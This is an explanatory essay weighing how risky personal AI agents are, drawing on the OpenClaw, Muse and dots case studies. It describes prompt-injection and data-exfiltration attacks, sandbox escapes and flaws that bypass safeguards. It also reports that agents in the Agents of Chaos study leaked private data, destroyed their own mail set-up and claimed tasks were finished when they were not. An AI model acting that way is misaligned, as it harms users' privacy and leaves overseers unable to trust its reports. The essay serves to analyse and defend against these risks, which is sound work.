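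McKerchar's concerns are a good reason to keep OpenClaw, as it was when he wrote, away from personal accounts, but a weaker reason to refuse every agent. Several of them come from OpenClaw's design, in particular that it runs on the user's device and takes skills from a public marketplace. A cloud product with separately stored passwords avoids some of these problems, though not prompt injection. McKerchar doesn't recommend avoiding agents in general, and he calls managing the change "the only sane response".

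His claim may also be too strong for OpenClaw itself. Cisco's threat researchers called it an "absolute nightmare", yet a first-hand review on the company's own blog, Cisco (2026), judged it a real step towards usable agents, provided users set boundaries. In Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*, O'Reilly, by then OpenClaw's security adviser, described a workable compromise in which the agent gets its own machine, email address and chat account, and is told things only when it needs them. The retired teacher could then forward her electricity bill to the agent's address. A forged bill might still fool it, but no bank sends password resets to that mailbox. The agent could do some work for her without access to her personal accounts, though she would have to sort her own inbox.

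### What abstention costs

How much people give up by keeping agents away from their personal accounts depends on the task. Several of the benefits that the foundation lists for journalists, such as finding public sources and following a topic, don't require a private account, so people can still have them. They lose help with email, calendars and bills. Someone who would save 20 minutes a day on these gives up about 120 hours a year.

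Keeping agents away from personal accounts is more than an inconvenience for some people. Without an agent, a person who can't use a keyboard for long, or who finds official forms overwhelming, may have to give a relative or carer their bank password. That has its own risks and reduces the person's privacy and independence. Neither Microsoft's post nor the foundation's guide mentions disabled users. Both compare using an agent with managing one's own accounts, which is the wrong comparison for someone who can't do that unaided. The same objection applies less strongly to people who are merely overloaded, though they are also harmed when they forget to pay a bill.

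### Do bans drive use out of sight?

Critics of workplace bans argue that they encourage shadow IT, software that employees use without their employer's approval. Fernando Tucci of TrendAI told Infosecurity Magazine that a blanket ban "is lazy and just drives the problem into shadow IT". Diana Kelley of Noma Security thought a ban might suit highly regulated industries, but she cited a vendor's finding that employees at 22% of the organizations it monitored were already running OpenClaw without authorization. Adversa AI's *OpenClaw proved high-agency AI works* adds that the security company CrowdStrike has detected unapproved OpenClaw installations on corporate machines.

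These findings show that unapproved use exists, but not that bans increase it. Testing that would require comparing similar companies with and without a ban, and none of these critics cites such a comparison. Tucci also manages AI security products, and the Security Boulevard critique of Gartner ends by recommending a list of security vendors. McKerchar argues more modestly that refusing a tool without offering an alternative breeds frustration and disobedience, so companies should tell staff which tools they may use. Gartner's OpenClaw advice partly meets the objection, because it still allows an isolated set-up and uses the block to identify people who try to get round it.

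Concealment is less of a problem at home because users have no employer to hide from. The more immediate danger is that people who are told only not to connect an agent to their personal accounts, and do it anyway, never hear the advice that would have limited the damage, such as using a separate mailbox. Microsoft and the foundation both avoid this by following their warnings with precautions for people who go ahead.

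Holders of the position also have a good reply to the objection that people who abstain miss out on an agent's help. Someone who abstains this winter can connect an account in spring, with several more months of evidence, but someone whose mail has leaked can't take it back. The reply is weaker for a disabled user, who goes without that help for every month of waiting. Abstaining is also becoming harder. The foundation advises people with highly sensitive data to avoid the AI features in their operating systems too, where possible, and concedes that turning off Google's Gemini on an Android phone is difficult.

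## The case that the danger is exaggerated

Sceptics accept that personal agents have flaws but argue that raw counts, alarming scores and staged attacks lead ordinary users to overestimate the danger. Peter Steinberger made this case most fully at the AI Engineer Europe conference, about five months after he released OpenClaw. He has an obvious interest in the argument, since he created the software and now works on agents at OpenAI, but he has also had to deal with the reports of OpenClaw's flaws.

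### More than a thousand reports

In *State of the Claw*, Steinberger (2026) said that OpenClaw had received 1,142 security advisories (reports of suspected flaws), or about 16.6 a day, which implies a period of roughly ten weeks. Ninety-nine were rated critical. The conference cautions that the transcript behind its written version of the talk has not been fully edited, but Video Highlight's *State of the Claw*, an automatic summary of the recording, gives the same three figures.

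The maintainers had published about 469 of the advisories and closed 60%. If "closed" means closed without publication, the two groups account for nearly all the reports, and most reports did not lead to a published advisory. The closed reports were not necessarily all false alarms, because OpenClaw's developers usually close prompt injection reports as a matter of policy.

Steinberger thinks AI tools wrote many of the reports and now produce them faster than volunteers can check them. The maintainers still have to read each one, few arrive with a usable fix, and a hurried repair can break the product. The number of reports therefore partly reflects how popular OpenClaw is and how easy it has become to look for flaws.

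A machine-written report can still be right, however. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the widely used networking tool curl, had complained for months about worthless AI-generated reports. In April he said there was now less slop and that many of the reports were "really good" (reposted by Willison, 2026). Steinberger also gives the example of testing NemoClaw, Nvidia's more secure version of OpenClaw, with an AI security tool. The tool found several ways past NemoClaw's protections within half an hour, and attackers can use similar tools.

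Independent counts also suggest that OpenClaw had many flaws. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a guide from Singapore's media and technology regulator, cites over 400 OpenClaw entries by late April in the CVE system, the public catalogue of software flaws. More than 100 were rated high and more than 10 critical. flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw is Cooked*, a post by a hostile critic, puts the total at 433 in five months. The drop from 99 critical reports to a little over 10 critical entries partly supports Steinberger's complaint about inflated ratings, though different people may have assigned the two sets of ratings. Even so, 400 catalogued flaws in five months are too many to dismiss.

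False alarms are common in the marketplace for skills too. OpenClaw says its team closed more than 700 moderation cases on ClawHub in one month, and about 460 were appeals from authors whose skills an automated filter had wrongly flagged. But IMDA cites a security firm's count of 824 malicious skills on ClawHub in mid-February.

### What "critical" means

Most of these ratings come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which converts answers to a fixed set of questions into a score from 0 to 10. A score of 7.0 to 8.9 is "high" and 9.0 or above is "critical". Some questions concern how easy the attack is: whether it works over a network, needs unusual conditions, requires the attacker to have an account, or requires the victim to do something. The others concern how much the attacker could read, alter or disable, and whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component.

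The one-click flaw in early versions of OpenClaw, CVE-2026-25253, shows how the arithmetic works. OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026) lists the answers behind its score of 8.8. In version 3.1 of the system, they give:

- Exploitability: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84
- Impact: 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87
- Total: 8.71, which the rules round up to 8.8

The factor is 0.62 because the victim has to click a link. If the attack had needed no click, the factor would have been 0.85 and the score 9.8, which is critical.

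This calculation does not include how many people use the vulnerable set-up or whether any criminal is attacking it. The system has optional adjustments for known attacks and local conditions, but public databases usually show only the basic score. A "critical" rating therefore means that an attack would be easy and damaging where the conditions for it exist, but it does not measure how likely an attack is.

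Steinberger cited a maximum-score flaw that let a device with reduced permissions gain greater ones. He said hardly anyone used such devices, because most people have either full access to an OpenClaw gateway or none. *OpenClaw's Hypergrowth*, an AI-generated summary of the talk, adds that the phone app concerned had not been released.

Steinberger made a similar argument about CVE-2026-33579, a flaw that let someone with limited access to the gateway approve a request for administrator access. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-33579* scores it at 9.9, and OSV's *CVE-2026-33579* (2026) gives it 9.4 under a newer version of the formula. In the Hacker News thread *OpenClaw privilege-escalation bug*, he called the practical risk "very low", especially for a personal assistant with a single user. If the owner is the only person with access, nobody else can exploit the flaw.

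Other commenters replied that 135,000 OpenClaw installations were open to the internet and that 63% of them, or about 85,000, required no login, so anyone could take the first step. Several people in the thread looked for the source of these figures and could not find one. Krebs on Security reported hundreds of exposed servers, which shows that some owners don't follow the recommended set-up, but that is far fewer than 85,000. The Reddit post behind the thread told OpenClaw users that they had probably been hacked, but even on its own figures, only about one installation in six was open to the internet without a login, and those had not necessarily been hacked.

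A more useful format lists damage and likelihood separately. GCVE's *CVE-2026-53810* (2026), which covers another OpenClaw flaw, includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists the technical impact as "total" and exploitation as "none". Readers can see that the flaw is serious and that CISA knew of no attacks using it.

Evidence from software in general also suggests that more published flaws need not mean more attacks. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of published flaws had risen sharply in the first half of 2026, while the number that attackers exploited was not growing year over year. This supports Steinberger, though such figures include only the attacks somebody noticed. They are also a poor guide to prompt injection, which often works without any flaw that would be listed in a catalogue.

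Scores can also make the risk look smaller than it is, for the same reason. Steinberger himself warned about criminals who publish malware under names resembling OpenClaw's, and about a compromised code library called Axios (unrelated to the news site), which reached OpenClaw through its Teams or Slack connections. A user who checked only OpenClaw's own scores would have missed both.

### The Belgian alert

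On 2 February the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, the country's national cybersecurity agency, issued a *Warning* (2026) that called the one-click flaw critical and told users to "Patch Immediately!" According to the summaries of his talk, Steinberger regarded this as a panic over a feature that was harmless in the recommended set-up, where the gateway accepts connections only from the owner's computer or a private network.

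The agency overstated some things. By its own account, the flaw scored 8.8, which is high but not critical. It also wrote that the agent could trigger the attack by loading a malicious page, whereas OpenClaw's advisory describes an attack through the owner's browser. But the agency stated clearly that it had no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaw.

Steinberger's defence fails on the main point, because the recommended set-up would not have protected someone who clicked an attacker's link. OpenClaw's browser-based control panel accepted a gateway address from a link, connected to it without asking, and sent it the owner's access token. An attacker who received the token could use it to loosen the agent's restrictions and run commands. According to the advisory text in GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), this worked even if the gateway accepted connections only from its own computer, because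 the victim's browser made the outgoing connection.

The agency's advice was also easy to follow, because a corrected version of OpenClaw already existed and a home user can install an update in a few minutes. An exaggerated adjective does little harm when the fix is that easy, although it may make people less attentive to the next warning. In a later alert about a different OpenClaw flaw, the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium said that exploitation depended on "specific deployment conditions", which is the kind of context Steinberger had found missing.

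### "Agents of Chaos"

Steinberger also objected to *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a much-discussed academic study that gave six OpenClaw agents email accounts and placed them on shared servers on the chat service Discord. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make them misbehave. One agent refused to give an outsider a Social Security number contained in an email, then disclosed it when the outsider asked for the whole email. Another gave a stranger a list of 124 emails.

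Steinberger complained that the researchers had ignored OpenClaw's security advice that a personal agent should take instructions only from its owner. According to the summaries, he also said they ran the agents in "pseudo mode" and left this out to make the results more sensational. He presumably said "sudo", the command that gives a program full control of a computer.

The published paper does not support the charge of concealment. It states that the agents had unrestricted use of the command line, "including sudo permissions, in some cases", with no limits on their tools and the ability to rewrite their own instructions. Penligent, a security company, notes that the researchers also acknowledged that they had not followed OpenClaw's recommendations.

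His objection to the configuration is much stronger. The outsider obtained the Social Security number over Discord, where an agent restricted to its owner's orders should not have taken requests from him. But some results would carry over to a more careful configuration, because restricting who can chat with an agent does not help if it also answers email from strangers. In one case, a researcher emailed an agent a secret and then pressed it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting single emails, so it wiped its own mail set-up, and the email remained on the provider's server.

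In one respect, the test setup was safer than many home setups. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, separate from the researchers' files, whereas OpenClaw on a personal computer can by default reach everything its owner can. IMDA also warns that an agent connected to a shared channel such as Slack may accept instructions from anyone in it. A family or small office could recreate the most criticized part of the experiment just by adding the agent to a group chat.

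Shapira and colleagues say they were not trying to estimate failure rates, so users cannot infer from their eleven main cases how often to expect trouble. They also describe failed attacks, in which agents refused to forge an email's sender, alter stored messages, or obey instructions disguised as system commands.

### Compared with a human assistant

People already give their passwords to bookkeepers, carers and relatives, any of whom could steal from them or fall for a fraud. Criminals can also divert payments without an agent. The FBI received reports of about $2.8 billion in losses for 2024 from business email compromise, in which fraudsters typically pose as a colleague or supplier. A fair assessment measures how much risk an agent adds to these existing dangers. An agent could reduce the overall risk if it spotted forged bills better than its owner does.

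Shapira and colleagues touch on the comparison in a footnote. Two of their agents received an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said an impostor had taken over his Discord account. The agents rejected the claim, but they confirmed their decision by asking the suspect account. The researchers call this a real failure that "resembles a typical user with little security awareness".

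The comparison with a human assistant has limits. A fraudster who learns how to deceive one bookkeeper has to start again with the next, but wording that works on one agent may work on every agent using the same model. A human assistant also sleeps, hesitates over a strange request, and may be liable for theft. An agent has no motive to embezzle, but its owner may have nobody to recover stolen money from.

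### The price of caution

Even good security advice can take more time than it saves. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that people who ignore such advice are often behaving rationally. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. The average loss is six minutes per user per year. Advice that takes each user more than about one second a day would then use more time than the attack does, even if it worked perfectly. Herley estimated that if users spent a minute a day checking web addresses for signs of phishing, the time would be worth about a hundred times as much as all phishing losses.

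Reading an agent's approval prompts for two minutes a day takes about 12 hours a year, or $180 if the user's time is worth $15 an hour. For the retired teacher with a $200 card limit and a mailbox of bills, that is worthwhile only if she would otherwise almost certainly lose the $200. For the solicitor with access to clients' papers, the 12 hours are well worth spending.

Herley's argument is strongest against advice that demands constant attention. It hardly applies to a spending limit or a separate mailbox, which the user sets up once. It also requires an estimate of how often the attack succeeds and how much harm it does, and nobody has a reliable one for personal agents. Herley could point out that banks usually refunded victims of fraud, but no one can undo the leak of a message. And if a user decides that a precaution isn't worth the effort, the harm may fall on friends whose messages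 are in her mailbox.

### Few reported losses

Sceptics can point out that warnings about agents far outnumber named victims. That is a good reason to doubt that most users have been hacked, but it is weaker evidence that attacks are rare, because owners may not notice them. According to IMDA, OpenClaw by default stores its activity logs in a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart. Krebs on Security reported that an attacker who controls an agent can hide messages or change the agent's replies before the owner sees them. Even without an attacker, an agent's report of what it did may be wrong. In several of the cases that Shapira and colleagues describe, agents reported finishing a task when they had not.

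Steinberger also argues that stronger models have become better at handling a suspicious email or web page, as long as the software labels it as untrusted. He worries more about small models with little defensive training. flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw Creator Makes Strong Case Against OpenClaw* replies that people who trust a model will give it more access and check it less. The post cites the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that drivers responded to mandatory safety equipment by driving more dangerously. Agent users could plausibly react the same way, but the post offers no data on them, and later research generally found that seat belts saved lives overall.

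Steinberger accepts that the lethal trifecta is inherent to powerful agents, including OpenClaw, and that persistent attackers may still get through. He does not claim that better models solve the problem, and recommends configuring agents to limit the risk. A personal agent should take instructions only from its owner, an agent in a group chat should run in a sandbox, and a team's agent should have access only to information the team may see. Much of this configuration is left to the user. OpenClaw's developers call the default settings conservative, but IMDA calls them "permissive" and tells users to tighten them.

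## The case for limiting what an agent may combine

Simon Willison and others assume that a model will sooner or later follow a planted instruction. They therefore want the user, or preferably the developer, to make sure that the agent either has access to little data worth stealing or has no way to send data out. They don't tell people to keep agents out of their accounts, and they don't rely on models getting better.

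### Why 95% is a failing grade

Willison advises people who combine their own tools never to give one agent all three parts of the lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Companies promptly fixed almost all the data-theft vulnerabilities he had collected, usually by blocking the route the data took out. But when a user connects one developer's email tool to another's web tool, nobody blocks that route, because neither developer controls the combination.

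The alternative is a filter that detects malicious text. Sellers often advertise that their filters catch 95% of attacks, which Willison calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, he also disagreed with an Economist article that urged AI companies to build in redundancy, as Victorian engineers did when they could not trust their iron. He thinks this is the wrong model for security because if 1% of attacks get through, an attacker will look for one that does.

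An attacker can get past a filter that blocks 95% of attacks just by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the attacker has a 51% chance of getting through within 14 attempts and a 95% chance within 59. Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better than this, while one who keeps resending the same message may never succeed.

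The failing grade applies more clearly to a company than to each of its users. Suppose a criminal sends one message to a million agents and 1% of them obey it. The attack has 10,000 victims, and the company has plainly failed. Each user, though, faced a 1% chance of harm from that message. That might be tolerable for someone whose agent can reach only newsletters, but not for a solicitor whose mailbox contains clients' papers.

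### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October 2025, extends Willison's rule beyond data theft. It lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state (alter something, such as a file or a bank balance) or communicate externally.

Meta says an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. If an agent needs all three, a person must approve its actions or another reliable check must validate them.

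An agent that sorts an inbox and pays the electricity bill needs all three properties. Strangers can write to the inbox (A), the mail and the payment account are sensitive (B), and a payment changes state (C). Meta discusses a similar email assistant and suggests three ways to bring it within the rule. Without A, the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, so it would miss the first bill from a new supplier. Without B, it has no access to sensitive data, which makes it useless for a real inbox. Without C, it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft before it is sent.

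The last option suits the errand best. The agent reads the mail and reports that $140 is due, and the user confirms the payment. She could instead open a new session, enter the supplier and amount, and have an agent that reads no mail pay the bill, but she would then be doing most of the work herself. Strictly speaking, moving a newsletter to a folder also changes state. Since Meta's aim is to avoid the worst consequences, a sensible reading would let the agent file mail without approval but not delete it.

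A new session is supposed to start with a clean context, which is difficult for an agent with a long memory. IMDA, the Singapore regulator, gives the example of two stored instructions that look harmless separately: one to gather financial data in one place, and one to copy any such collection to an outside backup. If both came from an attacker, an agent that loads them is processing untrusted input even in a session where it opens no mail.

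Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, liked the rule's wider scope but soon objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", including untrustworthy inputs with the power to change state. He pointed out that this pair can cause harm even if the agent has no access to private systems or data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter to its user's security, as in a tightly sealed sandbox. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

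Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection but makes B harder to apply. Suppose an agent has no private data but can post on a public forum under its owner's name. Someone has to decide whether that account is a sensitive system, which depends on how much a bad post would harm the owner. Other pairs also leave risks. An agent that can only read mail and report on it may still pass on a forged account number, and the user then sends money to it. Meta says the rule does not sufficiently protect against problems such as spam or the agent's own mistakes. Willison still considered the rule the best practical advice for developers while no reliable defence against prompt injection exists.

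### Singapore's graduated advice

IMDA's guide to OpenClaw, published on 14 May 2026, applies the same thinking to a whole set-up. It distinguishes between personal experiments, use inside a company and services open to the public, and recommends stronger safeguards in higher-risk business settings. Companies in those settings should assume that an attacker has already got in, give each agent only the access it needs and monitor it continuously.

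IMDA recommends using several agents with narrow jobs, such as one for the calendar and another for coding, so that someone who hijacks the calendar agent can reach only the calendar. Agents should not run on a main work or personal device that holds sensitive data. A dedicated device or a rented server is better than a basic virtual machine or container (a lighter way of separating programs on one computer), which an agent may escape. Each agent should have its own accounts but, ideally, no access to the passwords. It sends a placeholder, which a separate program replaces with the real credential as the request goes out.

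The agent can then do low-risk work by itself, but it should get approval for payments, for deleting critical data and for other actions that are hard or impossible to undo. IMDA wants software outside the model to enforce this approval requirement where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a written instruction to ask first. Users can test the safeguard by telling the agent to clean up a folder and checking that it shows a preview and waits for approval. The agent must also be unable to change its off switch, network limits or activity logs.

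For individuals, the guide is stricter than this graduated approach suggests. IMDA advises against using the open-source version of OpenClaw for any financial transactions or sensitive personal data. Taken literally, this rules out using it to pay the electricity bill, yet IMDA also lists financial transactions among the actions an agent may take with approval. The two recommendations are compatible if the approval rule is meant for better-protected versions and for people who use the open-source version despite the advice, but IMDA does not say whether it is.

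### Lockdown Mode

Few home users will build such a set-up. OpenAI offers a simpler alternative, a ChatGPT setting described in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). Organizations could use it from February, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June.

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode closes routes by which data could leave. It makes ChatGPT read stored copies of web pages instead of live ones. ChatGPT also can't fetch images from the web or download files for analysis, and users lose deep research and agent mode. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page, personal accounts also lose the finance and shopping-agent features, along with any live connections and app actions that conflict with the protections.

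With the setting on, ChatGPT keeps its memory and accepts uploaded files, so an instruction hidden in a file can still distort an answer. The setting does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Users can turn the setting off for a single chat, and OpenAI does not guarantee that the setting will prevent every leak.

In February OpenAI said Lockdown Mode was for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organizations, and that most users did not need it. On its help page, OpenAI now recommends it more broadly to people and organizations that handle sensitive data and want stricter protection, which would include the solicitor.

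Willison (2026) welcomed the setting because fixed rules enforce it, so an attacker can't bypass it by persuading the model. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect users against a determined data thief. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, said the loss of functions was worthwhile for people at elevated risk but that the setting was not meant for everyone. The setting makes ChatGPT safer as a chatbot, but it turns off agent mode.

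### What people lose

IMDA accepts that a personal assistant needs autonomy and broad access to be helpful, and that users have to trade some of this for safety. Meta admits that the Rule of Two will fit some popular uses badly, such as agents that work in the background, where asking for approval may be disruptive or ineffective. These are serious concessions, because always-on help is much of what companies now advertise.

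Better designs may reduce the number of tasks an agent loses to these limits. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, takes the agent's plan from the user's request, so an email can supply the amount due but cannot add a step. According to *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of tests for agents, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence, a loss of about one in twelve of the tasks the agent could otherwise do. Some users would probably lose more, because they want the agent to act on what it reads. For example, if a parent says "do whatever the school's email asks", the agent cannot plan the steps until it reads the email.

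*Trident* (2026) divides an agent's work among three models. One plans, another reads untrusted text, and the third writes the rules for the task, while conventional software checks everything they produce. The model that reads the text must answer in a predefined format, so if a caterer's email contains an instruction to pay some account, the planning model never sees that instruction. A forged account number could still fit the format, so the rules would also have to restrict payments to accounts the user already trusts.

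### Who sets the limits

A limit doesn't help a user who can't set it up. IMDA's advice includes filtering the agent's outgoing traffic and regularly replacing its keys, which the retired teacher is unlikely to do. When OpenAI released its Atlas browser in October 2025, it advised people to use the agent in their logged-in accounts only for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. Willison called such decisions an "unfair burden" for almost any user.

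Developers and operating systems can take over much of this work. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes a system in which developers specify which files and network addresses an agent may use, and Windows enforces the limits. OpenClaw can already run inside it. Microsoft announced the system in June as an early preview and plans stronger barriers, partly because research shows that models are getting better at escaping sandboxes.

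Software can also detect dangerous combinations. The design in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) automatically removes an agent's permission to communicate externally when its other permissions would complete the trifecta. It relies on a company's data policy, which a household doesn't have, but a product for home users could come with a simple version turned on by default. Muse and dots also run inside limits that their makers set. Built-in limits spare users the work, but users must depend on the judgement of companies that also want their agents to do as much as possible.

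### Overlooked ways out

Willison thinks blocking the routes by which data can leave is usually the easiest limit to impose without making an agent much less useful. This works only if the developer finds every route, and Willison has recorded several cases where large companies missed one. Anthropic allowed its Claude Cowork agent to contact only approved addresses, but these included Anthropic's own file service, where an attacker could also have an account. Microsoft let Copilot Cowork email its own user without approval, but images in an email could carry data out when the user opened it.

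Lockdown Mode had such a gap too. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported in November 2026 that the security firm Check Point had bypassed the mode through pop-up windows, and that OpenAI had fixed the flaw. In March 2026, before personal accounts had Lockdown Mode, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* described a hidden route to the internet from the supposedly isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code.

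Advocates of limits can answer a gap like this by restricting what the agent holds as well as where it can send it. A developer can also close the gap for every user at once, but that doesn't help anyone whose data has already leaked. For coding agents, Willison recommends using only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief gains little. Giving an agent a mailbox that receives only bills offers similar protection, even if nobody has found every way data could get out.

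### Do better models make the limits unnecessary?

The assumption that models will fail to resist attacks seems weaker now than it did in 2025. Willison's *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* describes a public challenge in which people sent 6,000 emails to an OpenClaw agent and failed to extract its secret. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The models were running in auto mode, where software decides whether to allow an action. When human testers had to make that decision, only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command.

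Less than three weeks after writing about that test, Willison reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that led Claude Code to run malicious code hidden in a downloaded archive. Rehberger said the attack worked 80% of the time. A reader noted that it was not a classic prompt injection, because the model had not obeyed any planted instruction. This strengthens the case for limits, since a model trained to ignore planted instructions could still run the malicious code, while a sandbox with restricted network access would reduce the damage from either kind of attack.

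Willison accepts that training has made prompt injection much harder, but he still wouldn't deploy an agent where a successful attack could cause irreversible damage. Better models justify looser limits where the possible loss is small. The retired teacher might reasonably let a resistant model read bills from unknown senders and pay them without asking her each time. She should still keep the $200 limit on the card, because it causes her almost no inconvenience and also caps her loss if the agent pays the same bill several times by mistake.

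## The case that layered defences make the remaining risk acceptable

Muse and dots have the whole lethal trifecta because people want an agent that can read and answer their mail. Neither Meta nor OpenAI claims that its models are impossible to fool. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026), a vice-president at Meta, concedes that any such agent "will still make mistakes" and that attackers will sometimes reach it through the data it reads. Sheasha expects the protections around the model to make these failures rarer and less damaging. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* calls this approach "defense in depth", a term from security engineering.

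### How imperfect layers add up

Suppose 10% of attacks get past the model's training, a separate filter misses 10% of those, and a final check on outgoing actions misses 10% of the rest. If the layers fail independently, one attack in 1,000 succeeds, although each layer is mediocre. A persistent attacker will still get through eventually, as Willison objects, but would need about 700 attempts for an even chance of success, compared with 14 against a single filter that stops 95%. Each failed attempt also gives the company another chance to notice the attack.

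The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the layers fail independently. Suppose 1% of attacks use a method that defeats all three layers at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The overall success rate is then about 1.1%, eleven times the rate for independent layers, and halving the miss rate of every layer would only reduce it to about 1.0%. Such a failure could happen if the filter is itself a language model that fails on the same wording as the agent, or if two protections depend on the same piece of software.

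### Inside Muse

Each user's Muse has its own virtual machine on Meta's servers, with a browser and storage. Meta describes the machine as "contained so no one else's agent can reach it", in a launch statement quoted by Gear Live (2026). Someone who hijacks the retired teacher's Muse should therefore not be able to reach the solicitor's.

The virtual machine contains another barrier, a container that Sheasha calls the runtime cell, which holds Muse's core software, the user's working files and the tools the agent runs. A program with full administrator rights inside the cell has only an ordinary user's rights outside it. The cell has its own file system, and Meta blocks some requests from programs in the cell to the Linux kernel. Meta runs the security services outside the cell because it expects the cell to handle hostile material.

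The user's credentials also stay outside the cell. According to Mathrubhumi (2026), the agent works with surrogate tokens in place of the real passwords. Anthropic explains in an account of its own agents that if credentials never enter the sandbox, neither an attacker nor a model that has found a "creative" path can steal them from it. The payment company Stripe issues Muse's one-time card numbers, so a thief who copied one after a purchase would gain nothing.

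A separate set of models and classifiers inspects the inputs and outputs of Muse's main model, partly to spot prompt injection. Anything bound for the outside world must then pass through Sentinel. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) explains that Sentinel allows an action if an existing policy authorizes it and otherwise prompts the user for approval. Sheasha says the agent cannot override Sentinel.

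In Willison's example, an email tells the assistant to forward all password resets to an outside address. Muse's training should make it ignore the instruction. If it obeys, the separate models may flag the text. If they miss it, Sentinel should find that no policy covers mail to this address and ask the user. The attack would then work only if the user approved a strange request. But if the user has already allowed Muse to send email without asking, the forwarded messages might match that policy and be sent without an approval prompt.

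None of this protects users from Meta itself. David Singleton, the Meta executive who answered Wardle, acknowledged that the company could technically look inside a user's machine, although its policies forbid doing so. Meta plans a version in which users hold the keys and the company cannot see inside the machine.

### What each layer should stop

Muse relies on its training, the separate models and Sentinel to resist misleading content, while the hidden credentials limit what a successful attacker can take. These layers work better against planted instructions than against false information. A forged electricity bill contains little that a classifier could detect, and paying a bill is what the user asked for. The approval prompt may be the only defence that can stop the teacher from paying the fraudster, and it works only if she checks the account number.

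The virtual machine and the cell are meant to contain the damage from flaws in the surrounding software. A browser bug or a harmful add-on should give an attacker control of only the cell. Meta also reduces the danger from add-ons by writing the instructions for its main connections, such as email, with the companies that run those services. But Muse can write its own connections to other services, and the cloud isolation did not cover the Mac app, where Wardle found the flaw.

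The layers protect least against the agent's own mistakes, because isolation doesn't stop an agent from misusing access it is supposed to have. When Muse gave a stranger its user's home address, the message must have passed through Sentinel, if Sentinel works as Meta describes. The message probably didn't look like an attack, since a seller's agent was answering a buyer. To guard against mistakes, Meta relies mainly on training and on the user. Pogorelec (2026), in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*, reports that Meta designed its newer Muse Wonder models to ask for clarification and to check with users before important actions. Meta also acknowledges that these models make errors in multi-step reasoning, and it recommends human confirmation before any irreversible action.

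### The safeguards around dots

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists similar defences: a protected workspace for each dot, secure sign-ins, Custom Rules and a separate check before the dot acts. Each dot has its own computer in OpenAI's cloud and works in the apps its user connects. As with Muse, this isolation should contain software flaws, while the model's training and the separate check deal with misleading content.

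On 2 December, OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers and let the dots log in to websites with saved passwords. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that the dot asks to sign in, the user checks the web address and approves, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. OpenAI says that with the password manager 1Password, the model never sees the password. But a user who approves a login to her electricity supplier gives the dot access to everything on that site while the session lasts, so the dot could follow a planted instruction an hour later without needing the password. OpenAI acknowledges that a web page could still mislead a dot this way, although its defences make that less likely.

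Custom Rules let users set preferences for what a dot may do, so they are well suited to preventing repeated mistakes. For example, a user whose dot has paid a bill twice can require it to ask before every payment. But IMDA's warning about written instructions applies to any rule that exists only as text the model reads.

The separate check should catch what the rules miss, but it is hard to tell how well it does this from how rarely it refuses an action. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in which a comparable reviewer examined 720 and refused seven. These figures show that the reviewer seldom interrupts people, which matters for convenience, but not how many of the 713 actions it approved should have been refused.

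### Agents inside OpenAI

OpenAI also runs persistent agents like OpenClaw on its own premises, which is some evidence that it believes in the approach. Its article for developers lists the parts it combines. Trusted "control-plane" services manage the agents and are kept separate from them, because the agents should not be able to alter these services. The Codex sandbox limits what the agents can reach, and the automatic reviewer examines risky actions. The agents have their own identities, so that staff can tell an agent's actions from an employee's, and the company records what the agents do.

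OpenAI's engineers apply the same habits to Codex. According to OpenAI, they keep its credentials in the operating system's protected store, require it to log in through the company's workspace, and treat some commands as riskier than others. Its activity then appears in compliance logs.

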